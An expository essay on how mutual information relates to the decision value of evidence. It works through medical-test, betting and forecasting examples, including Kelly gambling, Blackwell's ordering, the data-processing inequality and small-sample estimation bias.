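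A horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything you know about the race. Good was answering A. J. Ayer's question of why you should bet on the basis of the second if both are correct for the evidence they are based on. He answered that consulting the rest of what you know is also a free observation. According to Torsell, Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument about repeated bets in 1931.

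The proof assumes that the person interprets the result correctly. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (Xu, 2026) describes a driver who sees a truck braking in the next lane and moves into the gap, without considering that the truck may be braking because a hidden car is cutting in. In Xu's numerical version, the driver's expected loss is zero if he doesn't look at the truck and 0.02 if he looks but doesn't draw that inference. If he does draw it, the value of looking is never negative.

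The proof also assumes that making the observation doesn't affect the pay-offs in any other way. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives cases in which it does. Someone who reads a crime novel for the suspense should refuse a free summary of the plot. In another case, a psychologist has predicted which of two boxes you would choose without evidence, and has put a dollar in that box. If you choose without evidence, you can expect to get the dollar. If you first read a note that names the right box with 90% reliability, you will follow the note and expect only 90 cents. Such cases limit the theorem, but they don't affect a doctor deciding whether to order a test, because the test doesn't change whether her patient is infected.

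### What a clairvoyant would be worth

The engineer Ronald Howard expressed the value of information for decisions as a price in *Information Value Theory*, a 1966 paper reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). He thought that most attempts to apply Shannon's theory outside communication had failed because the theory leaves out consequences.

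Howard imagines a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity. The most you should pay is the amount by which knowing it would raise your expected profit, and no real investigation of that quantity can be worth more.

In his example, a company is bidding for a contract. Its cost of doing the work is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1 million, and its competitors' lowest bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $2 million. The company's best bid is $1.25 million, which gives an expected profit of about $281,000. Learning its own cost would raise the expected profit by about $10,000, while learning the lowest competing bid would raise it by about $281,000.

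The company gets nearly the same amount of information from learning its own cost as from learning the competing bid. If we round both quantities to the nearest thousand dollars, learning the cost removes 9.97 bits of uncertainty and learning the competing bid removes 10.97. But the competing bid is worth 27 times as much, because the company can use it to bid just low enough to win, or to stay out if the winning price would be below its expected cost. Knowing its own cost only lets the company adjust its bid a little.

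### More bits and no use

Suppose a patient has either meningitis, with a probability of 0.04, or one of four strains of a harmless cold, with a probability of 0.24 each. The doctor can order only one of two tests. The strain test correctly names the strain of a cold but names a strain at random if the patient has meningitis. The meningitis test always shows whether the patient has meningitis but can't distinguish the colds. Treating meningitis carries a loss of 10 points, leaving it untreated carries a loss of 1,000, and colds need no treatment.

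The doctor starts with 2.16 bits of uncertainty. Each result of the strain test has a probability of 0.25, made up of 0.24 from patients who have that strain and 0.01 from patients with meningitis. After any result, the probability is therefore 0.96 for the named strain and still 0.04 for meningitis.

| | Strain test | Meningitis test |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with the diagnosis (bits) | 1.92 | 0.24 |
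| Chance of meningitis afterwards | 4% | 0% or 100% |
| Expected loss afterwards (points) | 10 | 0.4 |
| Decision value (points) | 0 | 9.6 |

Without a test, the doctor should treat, because a 4% chance of losing 1,000 points is worse than a certain loss of 10. The strain test doesn't change this decision. The meningitis test lets her avoid treating the 96% of patients who don't need it, although it provides only an eighth as much information as the strain test.

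You could reply that the doctor chose the wrong target. She doesn't care which cold the patient has, so the question should be "meningitis or not?" The strain test then has zero mutual information with the target and the meningitis test still has 0.24 bits, so the ranking agrees with the decision values. *Comparing Questions and Answers* (van Rooij, 2009) similarly measures how informative a question is with respect to a decision the questioner has to make. Combining hypotheses that have the same pay-offs for every action is a good way to set up a problem, because it removes bits that can't help the decision.

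But redrawing the target doesn't always work, and van Rooij argues that in general we also need to consider pay-offs. Suppose again that the prior probability of infection is 0.5 and treatment costs 10 points. The doctor can choose between the infection test and a sensitive test, which detects every infection but is also positive for half of uninfected people. The target is already "infected or not", so she has no irrelevant distinctions to remove. The infection test provides 0.397 bits of information, compared with 0.311 for the sensitive test.

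| Cost of an untreated infection | Treat if the probability is above | Value of the infection test | Value of the sensitive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 25% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 0 | 2.5 |

The sensitive test is always worth 2.5 points here because it proves that a quarter of patients, those who test negative, don't need the 10-point treatment. A negative infection test leaves an 11% chance of infection, so stopping treatment makes sense only if the untreated disease is fairly mild. A two-hypothesis target also doesn't resolve the conflict in the species example, where only the eye could change the best guess.

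The value of a given number of bits therefore depends on what they are about and on how they are spread over the results. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) compares the best and worst observations for a decision among those that provide the same amount of information. With the best observation, even a tiny amount of information is worth something, and each further increase is worth no more than the one before. With the worst, the first small amount is almost always worth nothing. If the mutual information is zero, the decision value is also zero whenever the pay-offs depend only on the action and the target, because no result would change the probabilities of the target.

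### Tests that are better for every decision

One test is sometimes at least as good as another for every decision a doctor might face. The statistician David Blackwell studied this relation in the early 1950s. In Ginebra's account, experiment E is "sufficient for" experiment F if someone with the result of E could use a random device to produce results with the same probabilities as F's under every hypothesis.

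For example, a worse version of the infection test might also detect 90% of infections but be positive for 40% of uninfected people instead of 20%. A doctor with the original test could imitate the worse one by spinning a wheel with 35 equal slots after each result. She would change a positive result to negative if the wheel landed on one particular slot, and a negative result to positive if it landed on any of nine chosen slots. Infected people would then test positive with probability 0.9 × 34/35 + 0.1 × 9/35 = 0.9, and uninfected people with probability 0.2 × 34/35 + 0.8 × 9/35 = 0.4.

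She can do this without knowing whether the patient is infected. Any plan she could follow with the worse test is therefore also available with the infection test, so the infection test is at least as good for every decision. Blackwell's theorem adds the converse, that if one experiment is at least as good as another for every decision, its results can be used to imitate the other's in this way. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives a third equivalent condition, that the better experiment reduces expected uncertainty at least as much by every concave measure.

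Mutual information never contradicts Blackwell's ordering, because Shannon entropy is concave. Suppose one test for an infection ranks at least as high as another in Blackwell's ordering. Then the second test can be imitated by running the first and spinning a wheel whose odds depend only on the first test's result. The spin can't add information about the infection, so the second test's mutual information with the infection is no greater than the first's.

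Blackwell's ordering doesn't rank the infection test against the sensitive test, because each is better for some decisions. It also doesn't rank the strain test against the meningitis test, since a doctor might need to know the strain for some other purpose. Mutual information ranks both pairs because it gives each test a number. Ginebra argues that ranking all experiments requires a single number, but that this number can capture only one aspect of their information. Therefore, using mutual information to rank the pairs that Blackwell's ordering leaves unranked means choosing which aspect matters, and someone with different pay-offs can reasonably reverse the ranking.

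Which of two experiments reduces uncertainty more can depend on the prior. Feldman, in *Some Properties of Bayesian Orderings of Experiments*, shows that if we require one experiment to reduce uncertainty at least as much as another at every prior, a measure of uncertainty leaves some pairs of experiments unranked.

### Measures that come from decisions

DeGroot (1962), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, generalised Lindley's approach. Like Lindley, he defined the information in an experiment as the expected reduction in uncertainty, but he let the experimenter choose a measure of uncertainty that suits how she will use the knowledge. If she knows her possible actions and their losses, these determine the measure.

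In the treatment example where an untreated infection means a loss of 40 points, a doctor who knew which patients were infected would treat only the infected half and lose 5 points per patient on average. Without a test she loses 10, so her uncertainty adds 5 points to her loss. After the infection test she expects to lose 7.5, so her remaining uncertainty adds 2.5. The decision value of the test is the expected reduction in this added loss, 2.5 points.

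Frankel and Kamenica call a measure of uncertainty valid if it equals the expected loss from not knowing the truth in some decision. The valid measures are exactly the concave ones that are zero when one hypothesis is certain. The expected reduction in any concave measure is also the value of the observation for some decision. Mutual information has this property because it is the expected reduction in Shannon entropy, but the expected reductions in quadratic entropy and infinitely many other measures have it too. The property is therefore no reason to prefer mutual information to them.

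Their main result is about the information in a single result. A measure equals the value of news for some decision if and only if it has three properties:

- News that doesn't change any probability has no information.
- No news has a negative amount of information.
- The expected total from two observations doesn't depend on the order in which you make them.

The drop in entropy fails because it can be negative. The straight-line distance between the prior and the posterior fails because the expected total can depend on the order in which the evidence arrives. The Kullback-Leibler divergence has all three properties. The sum of its values for particular results need not equal its value for all of them together, but the condition on order applies only to expected totals.

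Frankel and Kamenica value evidence by comparing the old action with the new one under the updated probabilities. *Changes in Utility as Information* defines *observed information* as the change in how well the person can expect to do, which can be negative. Suppose a doctor screens a population in which 1% are infected, and an untreated infection leads to a loss of 400 points. Before the test, she doesn't plan to treat and expects to lose 4 points. A positive result raises the probability of infection to 4.3%, so she treats and loses 10 points. The observed information is −6 points because her expected loss has risen from 4 to 10. Frankel and Kamenica's measure is 7.4 points because she would now expect to lose 17.4 if she didn't treat. Averaged over the possible test results, both measures equal 1.5 points.

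Mutual information is the value of evidence when your decision is to announce probabilities and you receive the logarithmic score. Frankel and Kamenica point out that no decision with only finite pay-offs has entropy as its cost of uncertainty. Someone certain that a patient is uninfected would choose some action, and if she still chose it when the probability of infection was p, her expected loss from uncertainty would be at most p times a fixed amount. Entropy in bits is about 8 times p when p is 1% and about 21 times p when p is one in a million, and the ratio grows without limit as p approaches zero. Mutual information is therefore never exactly the value of a test for an ordinary treatment decision.

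Mutual information is closely related to the value of a test across many treatment decisions. For a yes/no hypothesis, we can calculate the test's value at every possible treatment threshold r and add up the values with weights. Frankel and Kamenica show that weights of 1/(r(1 − r)) give mutual information, up to the choice of unit, and equal weights give the expected reduction in quadratic entropy. Mutual information therefore gives a threshold of 1% about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 50%. This suggests that it is a sensible measure for someone who doesn't yet know how she will use the answer but expects many of her decisions to depend on being nearly certain. But the weights add up to infinity, so they can't be her probabilities for the threshold she will face.

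### Kelly's gambler

Radar engineers had been designing detectors to transmit information at the highest possible rate, even though nobody was encoding messages. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) considered this unjustified without further analysis. He looked for a real situation in which the rate measures the information's value, and found one in gambling.

Kelly's gambler gets early but unreliable news of the results of a series of independent events over a private wire. He can still bet at fair odds, which pay 1/P(t) per unit staked on an outcome with probability P(t), and he reinvests his winnings. Kelly measures his success by the growth rate of his capital, the average base-2 logarithm of the factor by which each bet multiplies it. A growth rate of 1 is equivalent to doubling his capital with each bet.

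Kelly proves that the gambler maximises this rate by dividing his whole capital among the outcomes in proportion to their posterior probabilities. If he has staked a share P(t|e) on the outcome that occurs, his capital is multiplied by P(t|e)/P(t). The growth rate is therefore

Σ P(t,e) log₂ [P(t|e) / P(t)]

which is the joint form of mutual information. Without the wire, his growth rate at fair odds would be zero.

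Suppose he could see each patient's test result and then bet at even odds on whether the patient is infected. After a positive result, he stakes 81.8% of his capital on "infected" and 18.2% on "uninfected". This multiplies his capital by 1.636 if the patient is infected and by 0.364 if not. The base-2 logarithms of these factors are 0.710 and −1.459, the same values as in the table for the joint form. His growth rate is 0.397 bits per bet, so over many bets his capital grows by about 32% a bet, or about 250-fold over 20 bets.

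The gambler would have a higher expected fortune if he staked everything on the likelier outcome each time. The test points to the truth 85% of the time, so his expected capital after 20 bets would be about 40,000 times what he started with. But he would have a 96% chance of having lost everything, and if he kept playing, he would be certain to go broke eventually. Kelly's strategy is better in the long run, regardless of how much he values extra wealth, because each bet multiplies his capital, so the logarithms of the results add up.

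The result also holds for unfair odds if the bookmaker takes no cut. The wire still increases the best possible growth rate by exactly the mutual information, because the odds contribute the same amount with or without the wire. If the bookmaker takes a cut, the formulas are more complicated and the relation is less direct. Erkip and Cover (1998), in *The Efficiency of Investment Information*, cite a proof by Barron and Cover that in a general stock market, mutual information is only an upper limit on how much extra information can raise an investor's growth rate.

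This result depends on the gambler reinvesting his winnings. Kelly imagines a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest what he wins. He should bet on the outcome with the highest expected return, which at even odds is the more probable one. Suppose the prior probability of infection is 0.5, and he can use either the conclusive test, which detects 10% of infections and never gives a false positive, or the weak test, which is right 62% of the time. The conclusive test provides more information, so a gambler who reinvests should choose it. But guesses based on it are right only 55% of the time, so the gambler with one dollar a week would win an average of 10 cents a week with it, compared with 24 cents with the weak test.

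## Several pieces of evidence together

At a prior of 0.5, the infection test has 0.397 bits of mutual information with whether the patient is infected. Two such tests with independent errors have 0.611 bits together, so the second test adds only 0.213. To value additional evidence, we need a version of mutual information that starts from what the doctor already knows.

### What the next observation adds

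Conditional mutual information is the further reduction in uncertainty about T that you should expect from observing E₂ once you have the result of E₁:

I(T;E₂|E₁) = H(T|E₁) − H(T|E₁,E₂)

Here H(T|E₁,E₂) is the uncertainty you should expect to remain after both observations. You can calculate the difference by finding the ordinary mutual information of E₂ for each possible result of E₁, using the posterior as the new prior, and then averaging over those results. The second infection test is worth 0.258 bits if the first was positive and 0.159 bits if it was negative. The first test's results have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, so the average is 0.213 bits. None of the values in the average can be negative, so conditional mutual information can't be negative either.

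Adding and subtracting H(T|E₁) gives the chain rule for mutual information:

I(T;E₁,E₂) = [H(T) − H(T|E₁)] + [H(T|E₁) − H(T|E₁,E₂)] = I(T;E₁) + I(T;E₂|E₁)

The total information from several observations doesn't depend on their order, but the contribution of each one does. In Benish's data on suspected blood clots, the risk score gives 0.111 bits of information about the diagnosis, the blood test gives 0.125, and the two together give 0.197. The blood test therefore adds 0.086 bits if the doctor starts with the risk score, and the risk score adds 0.072 if she starts with the blood test.

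If E₂ only repeats E₁, it adds no information. Suppose the laboratory sends the same result by email and by post. Once the doctor has read the email, the letter should not change her probability of infection, so I(T;E₂|E₁) = 0. But if she mistakes the letter for the result of a second independent test, a positive result will wrongly raise her probability from 0.818 to 0.953.

### Two coins that matter only together

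At the other extreme, observations that are worthless individually can determine the answer together. Suppose you toss two fair coins, and let T be whether they match. Whichever way the first coin lands, the probability of a match is still one half, so the first coin has zero mutual information with T. The same is true of the second coin. But once you have seen one coin, seeing the other determines T. By the chain rule, the two coins together provide 0 + 1 = 1 bit of information about T.

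It is therefore a mistake to discard an item of evidence just because it provides no information about the question by itself. Suppose that a burglary happened on either Monday or Tuesday, and a suspect has an alibi for exactly one of those days. Each day is equally likely for both the burglary and the alibi, and the suspect's probability of guilt is 0.2. Learning only the day of the burglary or only the day of the alibi doesn't change that probability, but learning both does. If the days are the same, the suspect is innocent, and if they differ, the probability of guilt rises to 0.333. The two facts together provide 0.171 bits of information about guilt, out of a possible 0.722.

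Discarding items one by one is safe if they are independent of each other under every hypothesis. In that case H(E₁,E₂|T) is the sum of H(E₁|T) and H(E₂|T), while H(E₁,E₂) is at most the sum of H(E₁) and H(E₂). Subtracting gives

I(T;E₁,E₂) ≤ I(T;E₁) + I(T;E₂)

so two items that are worthless separately are also worthless together. The burglary doesn't meet this condition, because if the suspect is guilty, the day of the burglary determines the day of the alibi. With 20 items of evidence there are 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations, so an investigator can't check them all. She has to ask which items would be related to each other if a particular hypothesis were true.

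### Interaction information

Interaction information compares the value of two observations separately with their value together:

I(T;E₁) + I(T;E₂) − I(T;E₁,E₂)

By the chain rule, this equals I(T;E₂) − I(T;E₂|E₁), the amount by which knowing E₁ lowers the value of E₂. The difference is 0.039 bits for the two blood-clot tests, which partly duplicate each other, and −1 bit for the two coins. Some authors define it with the opposite sign.

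It can take either sign because knowing E₁ can both lower and raise the value of E₂. E₁ may lower it by already removing some of the uncertainty that E₂ would have removed, but may also raise it by making it possible to interpret E₂, as the first coin does for the second.

Benish gives a hypothetical pair of tests for which the second effect is larger. Separately they provide 0.281 and 0.083 bits of information about a disease, and together they provide 0.424, which is 0.060 more than the sum. A high result on one test tends to go with a high result on the other in healthy people, but with a low result on the other in people with the disease. The relationship between the results is therefore a sign of the disease, and a doctor needs both results to see it.

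An interaction information of zero doesn't show that the observations are unrelated, because the two effects can cancel. Suppose someone tosses three fair coins, and you want to know how the first two landed. Ann tells you how the first and third coins landed. Bob tells you how the first landed and whether the second and third match. Each alone gives you 1 bit about the first two coins, and together they give you 2, so the interaction information is zero. But both told you about the first coin, and you can work out the second only by combining what they said.

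### Summaries and retellings

The data-processing inequality sets a limit on second-hand evidence. Let E be some evidence and Z a summary or retelling of it, made by someone who has no other source of information about T. Then

I(T;Z) ≤ I(T;E)

The proof applies the chain rule to E and Z in both orders:

I(T;E) + I(T;Z|E) = I(T;Z) + I(T;E|Z)

Since the retelling Z depends on T only through E, it adds nothing about T once you have E, so I(T;Z|E) = 0. Therefore I(T;Z) = I(T;E) − I(T;E|Z). The last term can't be negative, and it is the information about T that the retelling has lost.

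A summary loses nothing if the details it leaves out have no bearing on the target. If you want to know how often a bent coin lands heads, the number of heads in 100 tosses is as good as the full sequence. Most summaries lose something. Benish considers a blood test whose readings follow a bell curve in healthy people and another bell curve, centered one standard deviation higher, in people with a disease. If the prior probability of disease is 0.2, the exact reading provides 0.106 bits of information about the disease. If the laboratory reports only "normal" or "abnormal", the result provides 0.071 bits even with the best possible cutoff.

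Testimony works the same way. Suppose a witness is as reliable as the infection test, so she says she saw the suspect at the scene 90% of the time when he was there and 20% of the time when he wasn't. At a prior of 0.5, her account gives 0.397 bits of information about whether he was there. If a friend repeats it but gets it backwards 10% of the time, the friend's version gives 0.242 bits. If a second friend repeats the first friend's version with the same error rate, 0.151 bits are left.

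The limit also applies to any number of retellings taken together. If ten friends heard the story from this witness, a court that questions all ten can almost certainly work out what she said, but it can't get more than 0.397 bits about the suspect from them. Ten witnesses who were each as reliable as she is and made independent errors would provide more than 0.96 bits.

The inequality doesn't apply if the person retelling the story adds information from another source. A friend who also saw the suspect's car near the scene may know more than the witness did. The inequality also assumes that you could have interpreted the original evidence yourself. Most patients learn more from a radiologist's report than they would from the scan.

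Roche and Shogenji state the inequality in two halves. The first, given above, is that a retelling has no more information about the target than the original evidence had. The second is that a retelling has no more information about the target than it has about the original evidence. Shannon's measure is symmetric, so swapping the roles of T and Z in the first half gives the second.

Roche and Shogenji show that a retelling can be worth more for the target than for the original evidence if we measure information by the expected sum of squared changes in probability, as the Brier score does. In their example, the retelling has a value of 0.059 for the target and 0.046 for the original evidence. The same happens when someone who has seen a playing card tells you only its colour. The report is worth 0.5 for the colour but 0.019 for the identity of the card, because squaring makes a change count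 for much less when it is spread over 52 possibilities.

The first half survives. The probability of a hypothesis after the retelling is an average of its probabilities after each result that the original evidence might have had:

P(t|z) = Σ P(e|z) P(t|e)

The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so the squared change caused by the retelling is at most the average squared change that the original evidence would cause. Second-hand testimony is therefore never worth more than the original under the quadratic measure either.

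### Choosing a series of questions

One way to choose questions is to ask, at each step, the one that has the most mutual information with the target given the answers so far. Computer scientists call this the greedy method. By the chain rule, the total information is the sum of the information gained at each step. The greedy method may still not maximize that total, because the choice of the first question affects how much information the later ones add.

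Suppose the answer to a yes/no question is on a slip of paper in one of 1,024 numbered boxes, and the other boxes are empty. At each step, you can either open a box or ask for one binary digit of the right box's number. Opening a box has a one in 1,024 chance of revealing the answer, so it gives about 0.001 bits of information about the answer. Asking for a digit gives none, since knowing where the slip is doesn't change the probability that the answer is yes. The greedy method therefore opens one box after another and needs about 512 steps on average. Asking for all ten digits and then opening the right box takes 11 steps.

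*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) proves that with n hypotheses, the greedy method can require on the order of n/log n times as much testing as the best method. It gives the same reason, that some tests are worth far more together than separately. It also describes an error that comes from choosing the wrong target. Suppose there are n equally likely hypotheses, each with its own test, and you want to know only whether the last one is true. One test is enough, but a method that tries to eliminate hypotheses without considering which distinctions matter may run the tests in order and need about n/2 of them.

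The greedy method does much better if the observations are independent of each other under every hypothesis. Each observation then adds less information the more you already have, as with repeated infection tests, so an observation that tells you nothing alone can't become informative when combined with others. In *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, Krause and Guestrin (2012) show that in this case the greedy method gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the information in the best set of the same size. They also prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share in general unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. They use the two coins to show why the independence condition is necessary.

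Another choice is whether to fix the questions in advance or let each depend on the previous answers. An example adapted from Chernowitz's *Leveraged Learning* (2026) has four equally likely diseases, A to D, and three error-free tests. Test 1 is positive for diseases C and D, test 2 only for B, and test 3 only for D. A doctor who starts with test 1, then picks test 2 after a negative result or test 3 after a positive one, will always identify the disease. If she must order two tests at once, she can remove at most 1.5 of the 2 bits of uncertainty.

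Chernowitz also compares greedy and optimal choices of four questions out of eight. In one case, the greedy choice leaves 0.405 bits of uncertainty and the best choice leaves 0.198. Each figure is the sum of the separate uncertainties about the eight answers, not the conditional entropy of a single target, but the example still shows that greedy selection can miss the best set.

Finding the best series of questions is computationally intractable in general, as Meder and colleagues point out, although a computer can find it for small problems by working backwards from the last question. They describe an experiment by Meier and Blair in which people had to classify objects into four categories by looking at up to three features. The feature that was most informative on its own wasn't the best one to look at first. People learned to start with the better one, but often only after dozens or hundreds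 of trials.

The loss from greedy choice is often small in practice. *Project Hermes* (2026) describes a system that asks people questions to check health predictions from wearable devices. On synthetic data, greedy choice achieved 94% of the information gained by planning three questions ahead, and took one or two seconds instead of more than 30. This is evidence that greedy choice works well for questions like these, but it doesn't apply to problems like the boxes, where greedy choice needs about 512 steps instead of 11.

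### Learning about the cause without improving the prediction

Scientists often collect evidence about a hidden cause to predict an outcome. That evidence can be informative about the cause but useless for the prediction. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether an antibiotic will work. She doesn't know whether the bacterium has a resistance gene or which of two surface proteins it carries. The two features are independent, the two possibilities for each are equally likely, and only the gene affects whether the drug works. A test that identifies the protein gives her 1 bit of information about the bacterium, but none about whether the drug will work.

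Let C be the cause, T the outcome to predict and E the observation. If E is related to T only through C, the data-processing inequality gives I(T;E) ≤ I(C;E), so the information about the cause is an upper limit on the information about the outcome. Applying the chain rule in both orders, as in the proof of the inequality, gives the exact difference:

I(T;E) = I(C;E) − I(C;E|T)

The last term is how much you would still learn about the cause from the observation if you already knew the outcome. For the protein test, it is the full 1 bit.

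Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, derives the right-hand side as the value of an observation to someone making a prediction. Young contrasts it with the method of Houlsby and colleagues, which chooses the observation that gives the most information about the cause. That method is right for someone who wants to know the cause, but someone who wants only to predict the outcome should choose the observation that gives the most information about the outcome.

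Young values an observation by how much it reduces the uncertainty about the outcome that comes from not knowing the cause. If E is related to T in some other way, this value can differ from I(T;E) and can even be negative. Suppose that C and T are independent fair coins and E is whether they match. Before you learn E, knowing C wouldn't help you predict T. Afterwards it would tell you T exactly, so E has a value of −1 bit by Young's measure. Young calls some observations of this kind "strictly harmful", but they don't make predictions worse on average, because I(T;E) can't be negative and so learning E can't raise the total uncertainty about T on average. In this example the total stays at 1 bit, and E changes only how much of it comes from not knowing C.

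In Young's main example, a hidden fair coin determines every outcome in one region, while the outcomes in another region are coin tosses unrelated to it. Data from the second region never reduce the 1 bit of uncertainty about an outcome in the first region, but a single observation from the first region removes it. Many machine learning researchers define "epistemic" uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, and measure it by the mutual information between the hidden cause and the outcome. Young's example shows that the definition and the measure can disagree, because the mutual information is 1 bit even though more data from the second region would remove none of it.

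## Estimating mutual information for real tests and forecasting questions

Calculating the mutual information between a test result and a disease requires the prior probability of the disease and the probability of each result with and without it. These probabilities can come from observed frequencies, one person's judgements, betting market prices or a statistical model. The formula is the same in each case, but the answer is only as accurate as the probabilities used.

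### Expected gain and real gain

A doctor who believes that the infection test has a 20% false-positive rate expects to gain 0.397 bits at a prior of 0.5. If the real rate is 40%, she won't even gain the 0.214 bits that the test then provides, because she will still move to her old posteriors, 0.818 and 0.111. Her real gain is Sewell's apparent Shannon information, the average improvement in her logarithmic score:

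Σ P(t,e) log₂ [Q(t|e) / Q(t)]

Here P stands for the true probabilities and Q for the doctor's.

| Real false-positive rate | Gain she expects (bits) | True mutual information (bits) | Gain she really gets (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.397 | 0.397 | 0.397 |
| 40% | 0.397 | 0.214 | 0.168 |
| 60% | 0.397 | 0.091 | −0.061 |

With a false-positive rate of 60%, the test would still improve the forecasts of someone who knew its error rates. It makes this doctor's forecasts worse because she trusts positive results far too much.

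Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, give an example of worthless evidence. In its simplest version, X and Y are independent fair coins, but someone believes that they match two times in three. She expects to gain 0.082 bits about X from seeing Y. The true mutual information is zero, and she actually loses 0.085 bits on average.

Pimentel and Cotterell prove that the real gain approaches the true mutual information as the person learns from more data, if the true probabilities are among those she considers possible. They also prove that the gain can't exceed the true mutual information if her forecast without the evidence is at least as accurate as the average of her forecasts with it. If her prior is bad enough, the gain can exceed the mutual information. For example, if she is 99% sure that a fair coin will land heads, and an irrelevant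 remark makes her drop to 50%, her forecasts improve even though the remark contained no information about the coin.

Real gain also doesn't obey the data-processing inequality, because processing evidence can make it more useful. For example, a radiologist's report can tell a patient more than the scan. Pimentel and Cotterell studied how much a program can learn about a sentence's grammar from a language model's internal representation of it. The representation can't contain more information than the sentence, but it can be much easier to use. With very little training data, though, some of the richest representations made the program's predictions worse than if it had ignored them.

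### Why small samples give inflated estimates

Suppose researchers try a useless test, which is positive half the time for everyone, on 10 infected and 10 uninfected people. They might see these results:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | 6 | 4 |
| Uninfected | 4 | 6 |

If they treat these frequencies as the true probabilities, they get a mutual information of 0.029 bits. They would get zero only if both groups had the same number of positives, which happens in 18% of such samples. In the other 82% the estimate is too high, and it can never be too low because mutual information can't be negative. The estimate averages 0.039 bits over all possible samples.

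Estimates also tend to be too high when the test is informative. Sample frequencies equal the true probabilities on average, but the entropy curve bulges upwards, so entropies calculated from samples are on average lower than the true entropy. For a variable with m possible values and a sample of N people, the average shortfall is approximately (m − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits, where ln 2 is about 0.693.

Mutual information is H(T) + H(E) minus the joint entropy. With R hypotheses and C results, there are RC pairs, so the joint entropy has the largest shortfall, and subtracting an entropy that is too low makes the answer too high. The net bias is approximately

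[(RC − 1) − (R − 1) − (C − 1)] / (2N ln 2) = (R − 1)(C − 1) / (2N ln 2)

For two hypotheses, two results and 20 people, this is 0.036 bits, close to the exact 0.039. With 1,057 patients, the number in Benish's data on blood clots, the bias for a yes/no test is only 0.0007 bits. But the bias grows quickly with the size of the table. For five diseases, six possible results and 100 patients, it is about 0.14 bits even if the test is unrelated to the diseases.

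Researchers can subtract the bias, which makes the estimate more accurate on average but can make it negative for a particular sample. The formula is also unreliable when many of the pairs are too rare to appear in the sample.

Picking the best of many tests inflates the estimate further. If researchers try 100 useless tests on 10 infected and 10 uninfected people each, they should expect at least one to show 0.278 bits or more, the result of 8 positives in one group and 2 in the other. They can correct for this by estimating the best test's mutual information again with new patients.

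### Medical tests

For a medical test, the probabilities of the results under each hypothesis come from a study in which doctors also diagnosed each patient by a more reliable method. For a yes/no test, they are the sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and the specificity, the share of people without it who test negative. The infection test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%.

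The prior should come from the patients who will take the test, not from the study. Researchers often recruit equal numbers of people with and without a disease. For the infection test, calculating mutual information directly from such a study's results would give 0.397 bits, but the correct value in a population where 1% are infected is 0.016 bits.

According to *Fifty years of Shannon information theory in assessing the accuracy and agreement* (Casagrande, Fabris and Girometti, 2022), the main drawback of sensitivity and specificity is that they don't combine into one measure of a test's quality. Mutual information does combine them, and Benish points out that it also works when there are several diseases or when the result is a number on a continuous scale. Doctors can use it to choose a cutoff on such a scale. Casagrande and colleagues describe how Somoza and Mossman chose the cutoff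 with the highest mutual information when they assessed whether how long a sleeper takes to reach rapid-eye-movement sleep can help diagnose depression.

Mutual information summarizes a test in a single number, but that number depends on how common the disease is. We can see this by comparing the infection test with a stricter test that has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%.

| Prior probability of infection | Infection test (bits) | Stricter test (bits) |
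|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.145 | 0.169 |
| 0.5 | 0.397 | 0.371 |
| Average over all priors from 0 to 1 | 0.271 | 0.254 |

Casagrande and colleagues report that Diamond and colleagues, working on heart disease, dealt with this by averaging over all possible priors, as in the last row. The result depends only on the test, but a doctor whose patients have a 10% chance of infection would choose the wrong test if she relied on it. The average weights priors above 0.5 as heavily as those below, although most people who take screening tests are healthy.

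Willis lists further obstacles for family doctors. The frequency of a disease varies between settings and groups of patients, and much of the evidence about symptoms and tests comes from hospitals, where patients are different. A doctor's list of possible diagnoses may also be incomplete. In one of his examples, a child has a fever and what looks like an ordinary viral rash, until the doctor notices mottled skin and poor circulation in the legs. Such a finding can make her think of diseases that weren't on her list. She couldn't have included this benefit when she calculated the value of examining the child, because the formula only covers hypotheses she has already thought of.

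### Forecasters' judgements

Some questions, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, have no frequencies to count. The Forecasting Research Institute has used mutual information to look for early signs of the answer to that question. Its researchers call the measure "value of information". Decision analysts such as Howard use that name for the increase in expected pay-off from having the information, but the institute's measure involves no actions or pay-offs.

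For McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, the value of a question is the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence between a forecaster's probabilities after and before learning its answer, which is mutual information. Each forecaster gives three numbers: the probability of extinction, the probability that the indicator event c will happen, and the probability of extinction if it does. The researchers can then work out the remaining probability from the rule that posteriors average to the prior:

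P(extinction | not c) = [P(extinction) − P(c) × P(extinction | c)] / [1 − P(c)]

The probability of extinction if the event doesn't happen can't be negative, so someone who gives extinction a probability of 1% and the event 20% can't give extinction more than 5% if the event happens. The survey software asked people to revise answers that broke this rule.

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record, and offered $1,000 for a question that turned out to be among the most informative. They turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters judged all 75, taking about a minute on each. The researchers then asked the same people for more careful forecasts on 13 of the questions, most of which had done well in the quick round, and on 10 popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus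 and Manifold.

Among questions that would be settled by 2030, the ones from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions. This figure covers only the selected questions, not all 75. For questions about 2050 to 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The comparison shows that people who set out to write informative questions can do so, but it is not much of a criticism of the platforms, whose popular questions are often interesting for their own sake.

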